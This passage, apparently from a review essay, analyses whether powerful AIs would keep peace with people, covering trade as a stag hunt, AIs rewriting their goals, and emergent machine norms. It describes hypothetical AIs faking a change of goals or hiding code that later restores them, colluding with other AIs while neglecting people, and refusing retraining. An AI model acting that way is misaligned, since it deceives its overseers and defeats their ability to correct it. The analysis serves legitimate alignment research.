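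Suppose that trade brings each side 0.5 a round for as long as peace lasts, and that both have a discount factor of 0.9. Trade is then worth 5 in total. This raises the value of peace to 8, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 5, so the game becomes a stag hunt. With these numbers, each side does best to keep the peace unless it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to attack.

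This works only if both sides gain enough from trade. If the AI's gains from trade are worth only 1 in total, peace is worth 4 to it and it still prefers to attack. People who realise this will attack as well, even though they would have gained a lot from trade. The AI's gains might shrink to this level as it learned to do what people had been doing for it, so the arrangement is least reliable with the most capable AIs.

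Critics have objected that an AI would deal with particular companies and governments, which want different things, rather than with humanity as a single player. One government might attack an AI that everybody else was happy to trade with. The law would also have to settle whether an AI may refuse retraining. Allowing refusal could leave developers unable to correct a mistake in the AI's goals, while forbidding it would leave the AI with much of its original reason to fear them.

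Peaceful trade could also leave people with very little. If AIs do most jobs for less than a person needs to live on, they could earn most of the income and legally buy most of the land. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could lose its influence gradually, as AIs replaced people in the economy and in government, without any AI attempting to seize power.

AIs that also used the courts to trade with one another would have a reason to maintain a legal system, as a defender of the proposal could argue, but not necessarily one that protects people. American courts once protected property rights while enforcing contracts for the sale of slaves, whom the law treated as property.

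### Changing one's goals to win trust

An AI might instead try to win people's trust by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its goals to give the programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

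In terms of machine motives, the AI commits itself by becoming an intrinsic cooperator, so when it later grows strong enough to turn the programmers into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Omohundro had allowed that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals to deter attackers. Miller and colleagues extend the idea to promises, bargaining and alliances.

They expect an AI to make such a change only if doing so would help it achieve its current goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would have no reason to change. The opportunity therefore comes while the AI still needs people's trust, and people must be able to verify the change then.

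Faking a change of goals would serve the AI's original goals even better. It could pretend to have changed, or it could really change but hide a program that restored its old goals later. In the second case, even the AI with the new goals couldn't be sure it would keep them, and would have to search its own code for the hidden program. Everyone else would find the change less convincing because it could be reversed this way.

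An AI's ability to rewrite its goals can also make its good reputation less reliable. People often keep promises because nobody will trust them otherwise. An AI that broke a promise could regain trust by visibly changing its goals to make itself honest. It therefore has less to lose by breaking the promise, and others have less reason to rely on its past conduct.

The new goals could also be unkind. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An AI that had made itself hate any share below $80 could probably get $80, unless its partner had done the same. Two AIs could also change their goals to benefit only each other. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance, each adopting the goal of making both products. They could then trust each other, but neither would care about people any more than before.

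Extreme competition could remove any concern the AIs had for people. Suppose each AI devotes a share p of its goals to being an attractive ally and the rest to its original goals. If a higher p brings more resources, and an AI that falls slightly behind its competitors doesn't survive, the survivors' p approaches 1 and their goals become almost identical. The AIs could agree to limit p to keep more of their original goals, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. An original goal of looking after people would last only if the AIs preferred allies that had it.

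### Norms that form among machines

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, hopes that AIs could come to favour such allies. In *Emergent Machine Ethics*, Yamakawa and Endo (2025) set out a programme for studying how ethical norms form when many AIs and people interact. They doubt that people can permanently control superintelligent machines, because human supervisors would be too slow, values that designers fixed in advance would become outdated, and nobody could manage everything that many AIs might do in combination. Yamakawa and Endo want AIs and people to develop norms together instead.

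Their programme has three parts. Researchers would use game theory and learning simulations to find out when cooperative norms become stable. AIs and people would evaluate one another's conduct, partly so that AIs could refuse to help with weapons or malicious software. People would train early AIs on human values and explain the reasons for those values. Yamakawa and Endo think that how we treat AIs now may affect how a later superintelligence regards us. *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) adds that the research into how norms arise is meant to be value-neutral, so it covers bad norms as well as good ones.

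The workshop took place in January 2026 in Singapore at AAAI, a large annual AI conference. It brought Yamakawa's group together with researchers who specify ethical rules formally and check that machines follow them. The organisers received 23 papers and accepted 11 (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*). In an invited talk, Elizaveta Tennant, who had trained agents with moral rewards, proposed combining learning with formal rules, because an AI that only learns may copy moral behaviour without understanding what is at stake.

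The claim that AIs will develop norms is plausible. Agents in simulations have learned shared rules from one another even when they began with different beliefs about what the rules were. The rules included limits on the use of a common resource and payment for work that benefited the group. Once most agents followed the rules, newcomers learned them quickly. These results don't show that the rules would be good for anyone outside the group.

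Yamakawa's hope for humanity depends on a further claim, the benevolent convergence hypothesis. *Proposing human survival strategy based on the NAIA vision* presents it as an unproven possibility that some advanced AIs will converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. In an earlier paper, *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism* (2024), Yamakawa considered a superintelligence that valued all sentient beings whether or not they were useful to it, but acknowledged that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that such values would arise by themselves.

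Yamakawa's main reason for adopting the hypothesis, in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), is practical. He argues that human efforts would be futile if benevolent convergence were impossible. This isn't evidence that convergence will happen, and the argument also seems wrong. If AIs would not become benevolent by themselves, people could still try to build in good goals, keep AIs under control or decide not to build the most dangerous ones. These efforts would then be more important.

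Yamakawa expects AIs to depend on people less and less for power, maintenance and new hardware, and he worries that humanity might not survive until AIs become benevolent. He therefore wants developers to train AIs to be friendly to humans and to monitor them instead of just waiting for convergence, but the monitoring should not be so strict that it gives AIs a reason to rebel. It is hard to know how strict that would be, because an AI with bad goals would have a reason to resist even mild restrictions.

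Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, one of the workshop papers, considers more directly when AIs would take people's interests into account. It applies Aristotle's classification of governments by how many rule and for whose benefit. A single superintelligence could be a philosopher king or a tyrant, depending on whether its designers gave it the right goals. A few competing superintelligences would probably form an oligarchy and neglect everyone else. Inoue prefers a future "ecosystem" in which AIs, people and companies depend on one another and so compromise.

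The argument assumes that AIs depend on people in a way that would protect us. If AIs depended on each other but no longer on people, they could have the same incentives to compromise among themselves but no incentive to include us. Inoue's analysis is conceptual and includes no experiments. Yamakawa and Endo also describe their framework as theoretical and leave large-scale tests for later.

There is some reason to doubt that norms would extend to people automatically. In Smit and Santos's model, the majority helped only its own members under some stable norms. An AI society with such norms could be peaceful, fair to every AI and free of cheating, yet treat people much as we treat animals. Researchers could test this by adding agents that can neither help nor harm the others to a simulated society, and seeing whether the norms that form protect them. They could then vary how the society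 starts. If these weak agents remained safe only where the first agents already cared about them, the designers' choices would matter more than how norms formed later.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that designers might choose to give an AI loyalty or reciprocity towards the agents that allowed it to exist, including humans. This value would not lapse when people had nothing more to offer, because it concerns what they have already done. But an AI keeps the benefit of existing whether or not it is grateful, so self-interest alone gives it no reason to adopt the value. People would have to build it in, and it would be more likely to last if AIs refused to cooperate with any AI that abandoned it.
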